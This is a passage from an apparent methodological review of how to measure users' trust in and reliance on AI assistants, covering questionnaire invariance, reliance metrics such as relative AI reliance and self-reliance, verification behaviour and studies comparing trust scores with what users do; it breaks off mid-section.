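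Unequal intercepts, meaning that people with the same level of trust rate an item differently depending on the task, distort average trust scores. If people think a list of references is "reliable" only when every reference exists, they may rate the "reliable" item 1.4 points lower for references than for summaries at the same level of trust. The seven-item average is then 0.2 points too low for references, and the average on the three-item short form, which also includes "reliable", is 0.47 points too low. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for a sign that users had noticed the assistant's lower accuracy on references.

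Researchers decide whether a step holds by looking at how much adding it worsens the fit. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), on trust in scientists in different countries, accepts metric invariance if the CFI changes by less than 0.02 and the RMSEA by less than 0.03. For both scalar and strict invariance, the limits are 0.01 for the CFI and 0.015 for the RMSEA. If the CFI were 0.952 with only the structure held equal, 0.945 with equal loadings and 0.920 with equal intercepts, the loadings would pass and the intercepts would fail. Researchers could then compare how closely trust is related to checking on each task, but they couldn't tell whether people trust the assistant more on one task than another.

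If only one or two items cause a failure at the third step, researchers can still compare average trust by letting those items' intercepts differ in the model and using the other items as anchors. They can't compare raw averages, because those still include the faulty items.

*Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* also describes two ways to organise the test. Researchers can put all the countries into one analysis, or they can first check the factor model in each country separately and keep only the countries where it fits. The separate check is worth doing for an assistant's tasks because it can reveal a task for which the items make no sense. But dropping that task could remove the one on which people are most miscalibrated, so researchers should report which tasks they dropped.

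When the same people rate every task, the model has to allow for related errors, since someone who reads "integrity" in an unusual way will do so each time. A more serious problem is that the test cannot detect anything that shifts all the items in proportion to their loadings. If high stakes lower every answer by half a point, and the loadings are equal, the model counts the whole drop as lower trust. Passing all four steps would therefore make scores comparable, but it would not show that accuracy caused the differences between them.

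### No test across tasks so far

No published study appears to have tested a trust questionnaire's measurement invariance across tasks or error rates with a language model, or across repeated occasions with the same model. Researchers have mostly compared groups of people instead. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* reports invariance across gender for an eight-item questionnaire on language models. *Trust in AI*, which presents a scale for distance learners, reports equal loadings for men and women.

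*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* tested whether its questionnaire worked the same way across genders and nationalities. It passed easily for gender. Between Chinese and American respondents, the structure and loadings were equal but some intercepts were not, so the researchers let those differ. This means people with the same trust answered some items differently depending on their country. Changing the task can probably have the same effect, because it changes what the items are about.

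*Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale* comes closest to a test of experience with AI. In that study, 576 Chinese users answered questions about acceptance and fear, and all four steps held between frequent and infrequent users. This is mildly encouraging, since frequent users have presumably seen more errors. But the scale measures general attitudes rather than trust, and even daily users give one set of answers for everything a model does.

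Scharowski and colleagues published the responses to their four videos, which could be used for a first test of the Jian scale. They checked the individual items for each video and found no substantial differences, then fitted their factor models to all the responses together. A natural next step would be to compare loadings and intercepts between the videos, although the two-factor model's fit was already in doubt because its RMSEA was above the cutoff.

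### What happens when good and bad systems are pooled

One model was fitted to all the responses, and the good chatbot raised trust scores and lowered distrust scores. The two scores are therefore negatively correlated in the pooled data, regardless of how they relate among people who saw the same video.

The published averages and standard deviations make it possible to calculate the size of this effect. Average trust was 2.57 points higher for the good chatbot than for the bad one, with standard deviations of 1.27 and 1.24. Average distrust was 2.50 points lower, with standard deviations of 1.25 and 1.55. If trust and distrust were completely unrelated among viewers of the same video, and half of the responses came from each video, then:

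- The covariance in the pooled data would be ¼ × 2.57 × (−2.50) = −1.606.
- The variance of trust would be 1.575 (the average within a video) plus ¼ × 2.57², which gives a standard deviation of 1.796.
- The variance of distrust would be 1.983 plus ¼ × 2.50², which gives a standard deviation of 1.883.
- The correlation would be −1.606 / (1.796 × 1.883), or about −0.47.

So a researcher could find a correlation of −0.47 between trust and distrust across all viewers even if the two were unrelated among viewers of the same video.

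Scharowski and colleagues actually found a correlation of −0.70 between trust and distrust across the chatbot and the car. Running the same calculation backwards for all four videos implies a correlation of about −0.46 among people who watched the same video. Trust and distrust then share about 21% of their variance, compared with 49% in the pooled data, so they look much less like opposites when the contrast between good and bad systems is removed. Some of the drop may be artificial, because the bad chatbot's average trust score was only one point above the lowest possible answer, which left little room for viewers to differ.

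Pooling viewers of different videos also makes the questionnaire look more consistent. If the videos shifted all the trust items about equally, and all the distrust items about equally, Cronbach's alpha among viewers of the same video would be roughly 0.89 for trust and 0.79 for distrust, compared with 0.94 and 0.88 in the pooled data. The lower figures are still decent, and they are more relevant for comparing users of one assistant.

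Pooling gives the one-factor model an advantage, because a contrast that raises every trust item and lowers every distrust item looks like a single dimension. The model still fitted badly, which strengthens the case that the answers contain at least two factors. The poor fit doesn't show whether the second factor is an attitude or a habit in how people answer negative statements.

### Differences between people and differences within a person

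A correlation across users and a correlation across one user's tasks can have opposite signs. Here are three invented users who rate the same assistant for two tasks:

| User | Summaries: trust, distrust | References: trust, distrust | User's average: trust, distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 6, 4 | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |
| Ivo | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Jun | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Between people, the correlation between trust and distrust is +1, because Hana has the highest averages on both and Jun the lowest. Perhaps Hana has strong opinions and Jun marks low numbers on any questionnaire. Within each person, the correlation is −1, because all three trust the assistant less and distrust it more for references. Analyzing all six pairs of ratings together would give −0.2, which describes neither pattern.

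Calibration across tasks depends on whether each person trusts the assistant more on the tasks where it is more accurate. If each person fills in the questionnaire only once, researchers can't separate this pattern from differences in trust between people. This limitation applies to many validation studies, including those in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, where each participant rated one system.

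Multilevel factor analysis separates differences between people from differences within a person by splitting each answer into the person's average and the deviation from it. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* applied this method to the Jian scale, but always with the same alarm system. The experiments varied how hard the students had to work or how often someone interrupted them, so the differences within a person did not come from changes in accuracy. A similar analysis for assistants would need people to rate an assistant on several tasks where its error rates are known and differ.

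### Can high trust and high distrust both be right?

Scharowski and colleagues think separate trust and distrust scores suit generative AI particularly well, because it does some tasks better than others. They illustrate four combinations of trust and distrust from Lewicki's two-dimensional view, each with a chatbot that writes good poems but gets scientific references wrong.

| Trust | Distrust | Experience so far | Likely behaviour |
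|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | None | Has no basis for either attitude yet |
| High | Low | Good poems | May also rely on its references |
| Low | High | Bad references | Avoids it or double-checks it, even where it is good |
| High | High | Both | Uses it for poems and always double-checks its references |

They consider the last combination, high trust and high distrust, preferable because both match what the chatbot can do. The behaviour in their example is sensible, but it may not produce high scores for both. The person has high trust and low distrust for poems, and low trust and high distrust for references. Both scores will be high only if she thinks of poems when she answers the trust items and of references when she answers the distrust items. If she averages her experiences instead, both will be in the middle.

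Either way, the two scores can't show which task the trust belongs to. Compare her with two other users:

| User | Poems: trust, distrust | References: trust, distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Kira | 6, 2 | 2, 6 |
| Leo | 2, 6 | 6, 2 |
| Mona | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

Kira, who trusts the chatbot with poems but not with references, is the user Scharowski and colleagues have in mind. Leo does the reverse, perhaps because he dislikes the chatbot's poems and has never looked up a reference. Mona trusts it equally with both. If they answer by averaging across the two tasks, all three score 4 on both trust and distrust. If they answer each statement for whichever task fits it best, Kira and Leo both score 6 on each, and only Mona's scores differ. No scoring rule can distinguish Kira from Leo, because they give the same answers to all 12 items.

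The claim that high levels of both are right for generative AI is based on theory. The video study didn't test it directly, because no video gave people a reason to report that combination.

Separate scores for trust and distrust still give some information that a single score doesn't. A user who scores 6 for both has probably seen the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses, and a researcher could ask which tasks she had in mind. Scores of 6 for trust and 1 for distrust are harder to interpret, because such trust is harmless if the user only writes poems with the chatbot but worrying if she also collects references with it.

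## Measuring reliance from behaviour

Kira and Leo may get similar scores on a questionnaire, but anyone watching them work would soon see that only Kira looks up the chatbot's references. To score such behaviour, researchers need to know what the person would have answered alone, what the assistant answered and which answer was correct.

### Answer, advice, answer

The standard procedure comes from research on how people take advice from one another. A participant answers a question alone, sees the assistant's answer and then answers again. The researcher scores all three answers against the ground truth, the independently known correct answer. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies collected a first answer this way.

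Some common measures describe how far people follow advice, whether or not it is right.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the assistant's / all final answers |
| Switch rate | Answers changed to the assistant's / questions where the first answer differed from the assistant's |
| Weight of advice | Distance from first to final answer / distance from first answer to advice |

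Weight of advice is for numerical answers. Someone who guesses that a job will take 40 hours, sees the assistant's estimate of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 hours towards the advice, a weight of 0.75. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, so their formula would give 1.33.)

The agreement rate is a poor measure of reliance because people can agree with an assistant without relying on it. Suppose a participant ignores the assistant, and each answers 90% of the questions correctly. They will still agree on at least 80% of the questions.

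Researchers need to know the correct answers to tell whether people followed the assistant when they should have. Overreliance is following the assistant when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Studies usually report each as a percentage, but they differ on which questions to include in the total. They mainly disagree about whether to include questions on which the person gave the same wrong answer before seeing the assistant's.

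Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave those questions out. If all three answers are the same, they argue, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. They calculate two measures from the disagreements:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the questions the person first got wrong and the AI got right, the share on which the person adopted the AI's answer.
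- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the questions the person first got right and the AI got wrong, the share on which the person kept the right answer.

Researchers have to report both RAIR and RSR because a high value on one alone means little. A person who always copies the AI has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while a person who always ignores it has an RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

### Two users who switch equally often

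Suppose two users, Nora and Omar, each answer 100 two-choice questions. The assistant is right on 80 of them, and each user's first answer is right on 60. Both users adopt the assistant's answer in 30 of their 40 disagreements with it, but not the same 30.

| First answers | Questions | Nora's correct final answers | Omar's correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the assistant right | 30 | 28 | 22 |
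| Only the user right | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 86 | 74 |

If they had always followed the assistant, each would have had 80 correct answers. Nora had 6 more than that, and Omar had 6 fewer.

| Measure | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Switch rate | 75% | 75% |
| Relative AI reliance | 28 / 30 = 93% | 22 / 30 = 73% |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 / 10 = 80% | 2 / 10 = 20% |

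Nora and Omar have the same agreement and switch rates, even though Nora chooses well when to switch and Omar doesn't. Omar does slightly worse than chance. If he had picked his 30 switches at random, he would, on average, have adopted 22.5 right answers and 7.5 wrong ones and ended up with 75 correct.

The same table gives three figures for Nora's overreliance. Of the 20 questions the assistant gets wrong, she ends up with its wrong answer on 12, or 60%. However, she had already made the same mistake by herself on ten of those 12. If we count only the questions she first answered correctly, the figure is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as a share of all disagreements, which gives 2 out of 40, or 5%. Readers therefore can't compare overreliance between studies without checking the denominators.

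RAIR plus RSR minus 1 is a quick test of whether people can tell good advice from bad. It equals the share of right advice they accepted minus the share of wrong advice they accepted, so random switching gives 0. Nora's result is 0.73 and Omar's is −0.07.

This test leads to a different reading of an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the rest also saw which words had influenced it. With the verdict alone, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%, which means that people accepted right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 28% of the time. That is barely better than accepting advice at random, though Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With the highlighted words, people accepted 39% of the right advice and 31% of the wrong advice, a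 larger but still small difference.

Explanations also look less helpful in other experiments when researchers analyse right and wrong advice separately. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR, so people seem to have followed the AI more without judging it better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). When most of the advice is right, the overall share will rise if people follow all advice more often, whether it is right or wrong.

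### How often people rely and how well they choose

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up two problems: following the AI too often or too rarely, and following it on the wrong questions. Omar, for example, does worse than the assistant alone, which suggests he should follow it more. But 18 of his 26 wrong final answers match the assistant's, which suggests he should follow it less.

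They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. This is 75% for both Nora and Omar. They then compare four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always using one's own answers or always using the AI's. Here it is 80.
- The benchmark is the best average score anyone could get by choosing between the two answers with all the available information. If the questions always reveal who is right, it is 90.
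- The constrained benchmark is the best score anyone could get at the person's own reliance level.
- The actual score is what the person got.

The distance from the baseline to the benchmark is the most that people can gain by choosing case by case, and Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

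Two more users make the difference clearer. Pia always follows the assistant. Quinn switches only 15 times, but always correctly.

| User | Reliance level | Constrained benchmark | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 75% | 90 | 86 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Omar | 75% | 90 | 74 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Pia | 100% | 80 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| Quinn | 38% | 75 | 75 | 1.5 | 0 |

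Omar and Quinn have almost the same score but need different help. Quinn should follow the assistant more often. Omar already follows it the right number of times, so he needs a way to recognise which answers are wrong rather than advice to change how much he trusts it.

The framework's weak point is its benchmark, because it depends on what people could have known. Suppose that ten of the 40 disagreements are about references, and that the user is right on eight of them, while the assistant is right on 28 of the other 30. If the type of task is the only clue, the best policy is to keep one's own answer on references and adopt the assistant's on everything else. That gives 50 + 8 + 28, or 86 correct answers, which is Nora's score. Her discrimination loss is then 0 instead of 0.4, although her behaviour is the same.

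If there is no clue to when the assistant is wrong, the best policy is to follow it every time. The benchmark then equals the baseline, and the two losses are undefined because there is nothing to gain from choosing when to follow the assistant. Schemmer and colleagues make a related distinction between systematic errors, which people can learn to spot, and random errors, which they can't.

In real experiments, each question is often unique, so researchers can't observe how often the AI is right on questions like it. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds. The upper bound assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows whether the person or the AI is right on every question, as in the benchmark of 90. For the lower bound, they group similar questions and assume the decision-maker knows only which of the two is right more often in each group. For a general-purpose assistant, it would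 be natural to group questions by type of task.

They also reanalysed earlier experiments. In one by Lai and Tan, participants judged hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at the task than they were. In every condition, participants would have done better by always following the AI, and even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from adding the participants' judgement to the AI's. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together than either can alone.

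In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed it more often than was ideal, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that this overreliance was why explanations hadn't helped. The reanalysis found that most of the loss in performance came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, and little of it from accepting too many.

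### Why reliance should not equal accuracy

Always following an assistant with 80% accuracy can produce more right answers than following it 80% of the time, so Lee and See's diagonal, on which trust equals capability, doesn't carry over to reliance. Suppose a user with Nora's first answers can't tell which of the assistant's answers are wrong. The assistant is right in 75% of their disagreements. She will get 80 answers right if she always switches to its answer, but only 75 on average if she matches the assistant's 75% by switching in a random 75% of disagreements.

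The right level of reliance also depends on the user's own accuracy. Suppose an expert is right on 90 of the 100 questions and disagrees with the assistant on 22, of which she is right on 16 and the assistant on 6. If she can't tell which of the 22 the assistant got right, she should keep all her own answers, because always following the assistant would lower her score from 90 to 80. In general, people who can't tell an assistant's good answers from its bad ones should rely on it 0% of the time if they are more accurate than it is, and 100% of the time if they are less accurate.

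Outside the laboratory, people can also check an answer, which takes time. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss from an error that nobody finds, and *c* the cost of checking. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and an undetected error costs 20 minutes to put right.

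| Task | Calculation | Expected saving | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for private use, 5% wrong | 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 | 0.8 minutes | No |
| References for private use, 50% wrong | 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 | 8 minutes | Yes |
| Summary for a client, 5% wrong, error costs 10 hours | 0.05 × 0.8 × 600 | 24 minutes | Yes |

The first row supports Lee and See's lenient standard for appropriate reliance. The last row shows that a person may sensibly check an accurate answer more carefully than an inaccurate one, because much more depends on the accurate one.

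People seem to consider both the stakes and the effort of checking when they decide whether to check AI answers. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. A respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". The complaint is fair for tasks where checking takes as long as doing the work.

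### When there is no first answer

The standard procedure asks people to answer before they see the assistant's reply, whereas in ordinary chat people usually ask because they have no answer yet. Answering first makes people think about the question and gives them something to compare with the reply, so the procedure may reduce the overreliance it is supposed to measure. In an experiment on predicting re-arrests, Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the AI's prediction immediately. That is somewhat reassuring, although Guo and colleagues think the comparison should be re-examined.

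*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes further problems with measuring reliance from behaviour. A conversation may have no single moment of decision, because the user asks, objects, rephrases and gradually adopts parts of several replies. A user may keep the structure of a long answer but reject one of its facts. There may also be no ground truth for career advice or a poem.

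One suggested measure of reliance for long texts is how much of the assistant's output remains in the user's final version, which can be estimated, for example, by counting the edits between the two. This accounts for partial use, but it doesn't measure whether the user checked the output. A student who verifies every sentence and finds nothing to change gets the same score as one who pastes the text unread.

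Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome when there is no correct answer. A user who relied on the assistant and didn't achieve the goal would be counted as overrelying. But good decisions sometimes turn out badly. A person who follows an assistant that is right 95% of the time would be counted as overrelying in one case out of 20, just because of bad luck.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) collected reactions to 540 language model responses, 360 of which violated one of the user's constraints. The researchers measured reliance as willingness to use a response unchanged, and recorded reviewing time and the use of sources separately. They didn't classify requests for changes as appropriate or inappropriate, because a participant might have noticed the violation or simply wanted different wording.

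### Planting errors in the answers

Researchers can plant errors in an assistant's output, so that they know which parts are wrong, and count how many of those errors remain in the user's work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, did this with 77 participants, who used a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Depending on the task, participants could detect the errors by common sense, by reading the article or by searching online. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

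Participants who let more errors through tended to skip the task instructions, copy whole sections and return to the chatbot's answers repeatedly. Those who let fewer through read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted. Some participants doubted a false claim, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted it anyway. Follow-up questions are therefore weak evidence of successful checking, particularly when they are put to the chatbot that made the error.

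These patterns are correlations, and the time limit may have contributed to them. Liu and colleagues set it so that participants would need the chatbot's help to finish. A person who pastes a paragraph unread with two minutes left may be more careful when they have more time.

Researchers can also use planted errors to measure reliance in open-ended tasks. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip and could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI, ten of which were impossible. They expected a bonus for each plausible use, and the researchers counted the impossible suggestions in each final list. Interpreting that count also requires knowing how many plausible suggestions each person adopted. Someone who adopts only four suggestions, all impossible, has a lower count than someone who copies all 20, but is worse at telling plausible suggestions from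 impossible ones.

### Who checks, and when

Surveys suggest that checking chatbot output is very common. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of participants said they always verify facts from chatbots, 51.6% said they always verify numbers, and 36.6% said they always verify creative ideas. But people may overestimate how often they check, so it is better to record what they do.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Participants saw the chatbot's answer from the start, so the researchers had no earlier answer from them to compare with it. Instead, the researchers randomly chose which of the chatbot's answers would be wrong, then compared how participants behaved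 when it was right and when it was wrong.

Most participants visited websites other than AI tools either on all six questions (82 people) or on none (63 people). Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on these visits, but people were more likely to make them when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. They almost never followed the chatbot's links, which made up about 1% of the non-AI pages they visited.

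Participants appear to have distinguished right answers from wrong ones very poorly, but they had little to help them tell the two apart. All six questions were difficult factual ones, and nothing marked the wrong answers. Participants also had little incentive to check. A correct answer earned an extra £0.10, which is 29 seconds' pay at the study's rate of £12.50 an hour, so even a check that was certain to fix a wrong answer was hardly worth half a minute.

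Counting page visits measures effort, so researchers should score the final answers separately. In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, while those who consulted other AI tools were slightly more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so web searches may be more useful for other questions.

The largest study of everyday behaviour, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from chats that people had shared publicly and chats that ChatGPT users had agreed to provide for research. A language model labelled each user message as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?"), challenging it or none of these. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, they checked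 or challenged it 28.7% of the time.

How often users checked or challenged answers varied greatly between conversations. In the tenth of longer conversations where users were most sceptical, they did so for at least 71% of the answers. These conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help but only 5.2% of those that began with a writing request.

The 28.7% figure has errors in both directions. Users who looked something up in another tab and then carried on count as accepting, so some checking goes uncounted. But the study also leaves out every answer that received no reply, which excludes people who copy an answer and close the window. That may be the most common form of reliance. The labels are imperfect too. One human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many cases the model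 missed.

The logs also don't record whether the answers were correct. Users may question technical answers more often because those answers are wrong more often, or because an error is easier to notice when it crashes a program than when it is a false sentence in an essay. To find out which, researchers would have to check a sample of answers from each type of task for correctness and compare how often users questioned the right and wrong ones.

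## Do questionnaire scores follow what users do?

To find out whether trust scores follow reliance, researchers have to measure both in the same study, because chat logs record what users do with an answer but not how much they trust the assistant. Porter and Fealing measured both, using the TOAST questionnaire for trust, and found almost no correlation between the two.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation that measured both trust and reliance (which they call "dependence"). The average correlation between the two across people was low, so people who trust a system more do not necessarily rely on it more. In experiments that varied the system's accuracy, higher accuracy raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised reliance.

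An earlier version of the review, Patton (2023), *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found 14 articles that measured both trust and reliance. It listed 25 correlations between the two, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71, and eight were negative. The mean was 0.15, so variation in trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. The true average may be lower, because one study reported a significant correlation but gave no figure for a non-significant one.

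The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from a sample of only six people, which is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.24 to 0.97. Among samples of at least 50 people, the correlations still range from −0.22 to 0.45, a wider spread than chance alone would produce. Trust seems to matter more for reliance in some situations than in others.

It isn't clear which situations those are. Patton expected workload to be important, because an overloaded person may have to use the system whether or not they trust it. But three studies that varied workload gave three different results. In one, busier people reported more trust and responded to more of the system's alerts, but they were less willing to assume that all was well when there was no alert. In another, neither trust nor reliance changed. In the third, busier people trusted the system less and yet spent less time looking at the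 task it was handling.

Watching a system may be a better sign of distrust than refusing to follow it. Patton calculated an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and looking at the automation, so people who trusted it more tended to watch it less. That average rests on three correlations, two from the same 35 people and one from six people. In a fourth study, where participants could click to see more information, those who trusted the system more looked more often (a correlation of 0.35). Patton left this study out of the average because clicking takes more effort than glancing. But checking a chatbot's answer usually requires clicking, so the omitted study may be the most relevant of the four.

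Trust and reliance can both rise with an assistant's accuracy even if the correlation between them across people is low. For example, when an employer replaces an assistant with a more accurate one, every employee's trust score might rise by one point, and everyone might follow ten percentage points more of its answers. These equal changes preserve the differences between employees, so if the more trusting employees didn't follow the old assistant more than their colleagues did, they don't follow the new one more either. The employer could use average scores to compare the two assistants, but couldn't use individual scores to identify employees who follow an assistant too readily.

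### Trust in a snow forecast

In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) asked 208 students, and then another 163, to decide whether to close a school because of snow. An automated forecast pointed to the right decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% for others. Each student made 20 decisions and learned the actual snowfall after each one. Students rated their trust in the forecast on a single six-point question.

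By the end, students in both experiments reported more trust in the more accurate forecast, but they followed it only slightly more often. They followed the 90% accurate forecast about 90% of the time. They followed the 70% accurate one about 85% of the time in the first experiment and 82% in the second.

Short takes this as a sign that students followed the weaker forecast too often. But if that forecast beat their own guesses, students who couldn't tell when it was wrong were right to follow it every time. Ideally, they would trust the 70% accurate forecast less than the 90% accurate one but follow both equally often. So when accuracy changes trust more than reliance, as Patton and Wickens found, people may be acting sensibly.

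For half of each student's decisions, the forecast came with raw data such as temperature and humidity. In the second experiment, the data pointed to the snowfall that actually occurred, so an attentive student could have spotted wrong forecasts. Showing the data raised trust but lowered reliance. It did not make students' decisions measurably more accurate, so they probably rejected right forecasts as well as wrong ones. Short suggests that students may have trusted the data more and the forecast less, which a single question about trust could not reveal. Similarly, users may trust a chatbot more when it shows its sources, because they can check its answers, but reject more of those answers after checking them.

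### Following an assistant that is always wrong

The most detailed evidence on AI assistants comes from four experiments by Jones and colleagues. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of them with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The advisor was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 or, in the fourth experiment, GPT-5) instructed to argue for a particular answer.

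The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. It argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. These are the percentages who switched, depending on the advisor's track record:

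| Experiment | Feedback | People | Confidence in first answer | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 123 | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 128 | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 106 | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 97 | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, language model | Yes | 140 | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | Yes | 123 | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

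When people got feedback, they followed a language model with a good track record more than one with a bad record, but the track record had no detectable effect otherwise. In Experiment 3, the always-wrong assistant did better than the always-right one, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

People without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, they gave in to the always-wrong assistant in 53% of disagreements and to the always-right one in 83%. But on the final question they followed both equally often. They had resisted some false claims without concluding that the assistant making them was a bad source.

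With feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 61% of people in Experiment 1 but only 21% in Experiment 3, the figure in the paper's abstract. The final question in Experiment 1 was one that participants were very unsure about, while in Experiment 3 it was the one they were most confident about and had answered correctly. Jones and colleagues estimate that people would switch by chance with a probability of (1 − *c*) / 2, where *c* is their confidence from 0 to 1. That gives about 40% in Experiment 1 and 3% in Experiment 3. Relative to chance, the two results are much closer, at about 21 and 18 percentage points above it, although the second difference falls just short of statistical significance.

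### How people rated the advisors

After the last conversation, participants answered several seven-point questions that were not from the Jian scale, including how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation. In Experiment 1, the average answer was 4.1 for the always-right assistant, 3.9 for the half-right one and 2.5 for the always-wrong one. Minutes earlier, the group with the always-wrong assistant had followed its advice 61% of the time.

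The contrast is a little weaker than it seems. People gave the rating after learning the correct answer to the final question, so anyone the assistant had just misled had one more reason to rate it lower. The rating also concerns advice in general, whereas on the final question people had almost no confidence in their own answer. The researchers paid nothing extra for correct answers, so participants had little to lose from a wrong decision.

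Even so, the result weakens one of the main arguments for trust questionnaires, that scores predict what people say they would do. McGrath and colleagues found that scores predicted this very well for imaginary systems. But in Experiment 1, what people said they would do was a poor guide to how often they had just done it.

The ratings did put the assistants in the right order, though. In Experiment 1, the assistant with the best track record had the highest rating and reliance, and the one with the worst had the lowest. Ratings and reliance matched most closely in Experiment 4, where participants rated the language model as more reliable than the human advisors and also followed it more often (83% against 65% across all conversations). A better track record raised both ratings and reliance for the language model but neither for the human advisors, even though participants could tell which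 humans had been wrong more often.

When ratings and behaviour differed, the ratings usually varied more with the assistant's accuracy. In Experiment 2, participants had no feedback and followed all three assistants about equally often. But their ratings of how often the assistant had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 3.0 for the always-right assistant and 4.0 for the other two.

These results all compare group averages, so they don't show that the people who rated an assistant lowest were the ones who refused to follow it.

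### Measuring both on everyday tasks

Liu and colleagues, who planted errors in a chatbot's answers, collected the data needed to test the Jian scale directly. According to the appendix, their 77 participants answered all 12 items after each of the three tasks, though the main text mentions only one trust questionnaire, at the end of the session. But the paper doesn't report the trust scores or compare them with the number of errors that participants let through.

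The participants' comments suggest the comparison would be worth making. Some who relied heavily on the chatbot wrote that its answers seemed "somewhat accurate" and that they had kept most of its ranking, which sounds like moderate trust with very high reliance.

The study also changed the scale by printing words from Jian's original clusters next to most of the statements. For example, "The system is reliable" appeared with words including "honesty", "promise", "friendship" and "love". A participant who thought "love" was irrelevant to a travel itinerary might have given a lower rating than they would have given the original statement. The sample is also small for estimating correlations. With 70 usable logs for a task, a correlation of 0.15 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.37.

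*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reports both trust and reliance. In the study, 26 NASA researchers edited two texts of about 300 words that a language model had written about scientific papers on Mars exploration. For one text, they used PaperTrail, an interface that splits the model's answers into separate claims, matches them with evidence from the papers and marks claims that lack support. For the other, they used an ordinary interface with links to sources.

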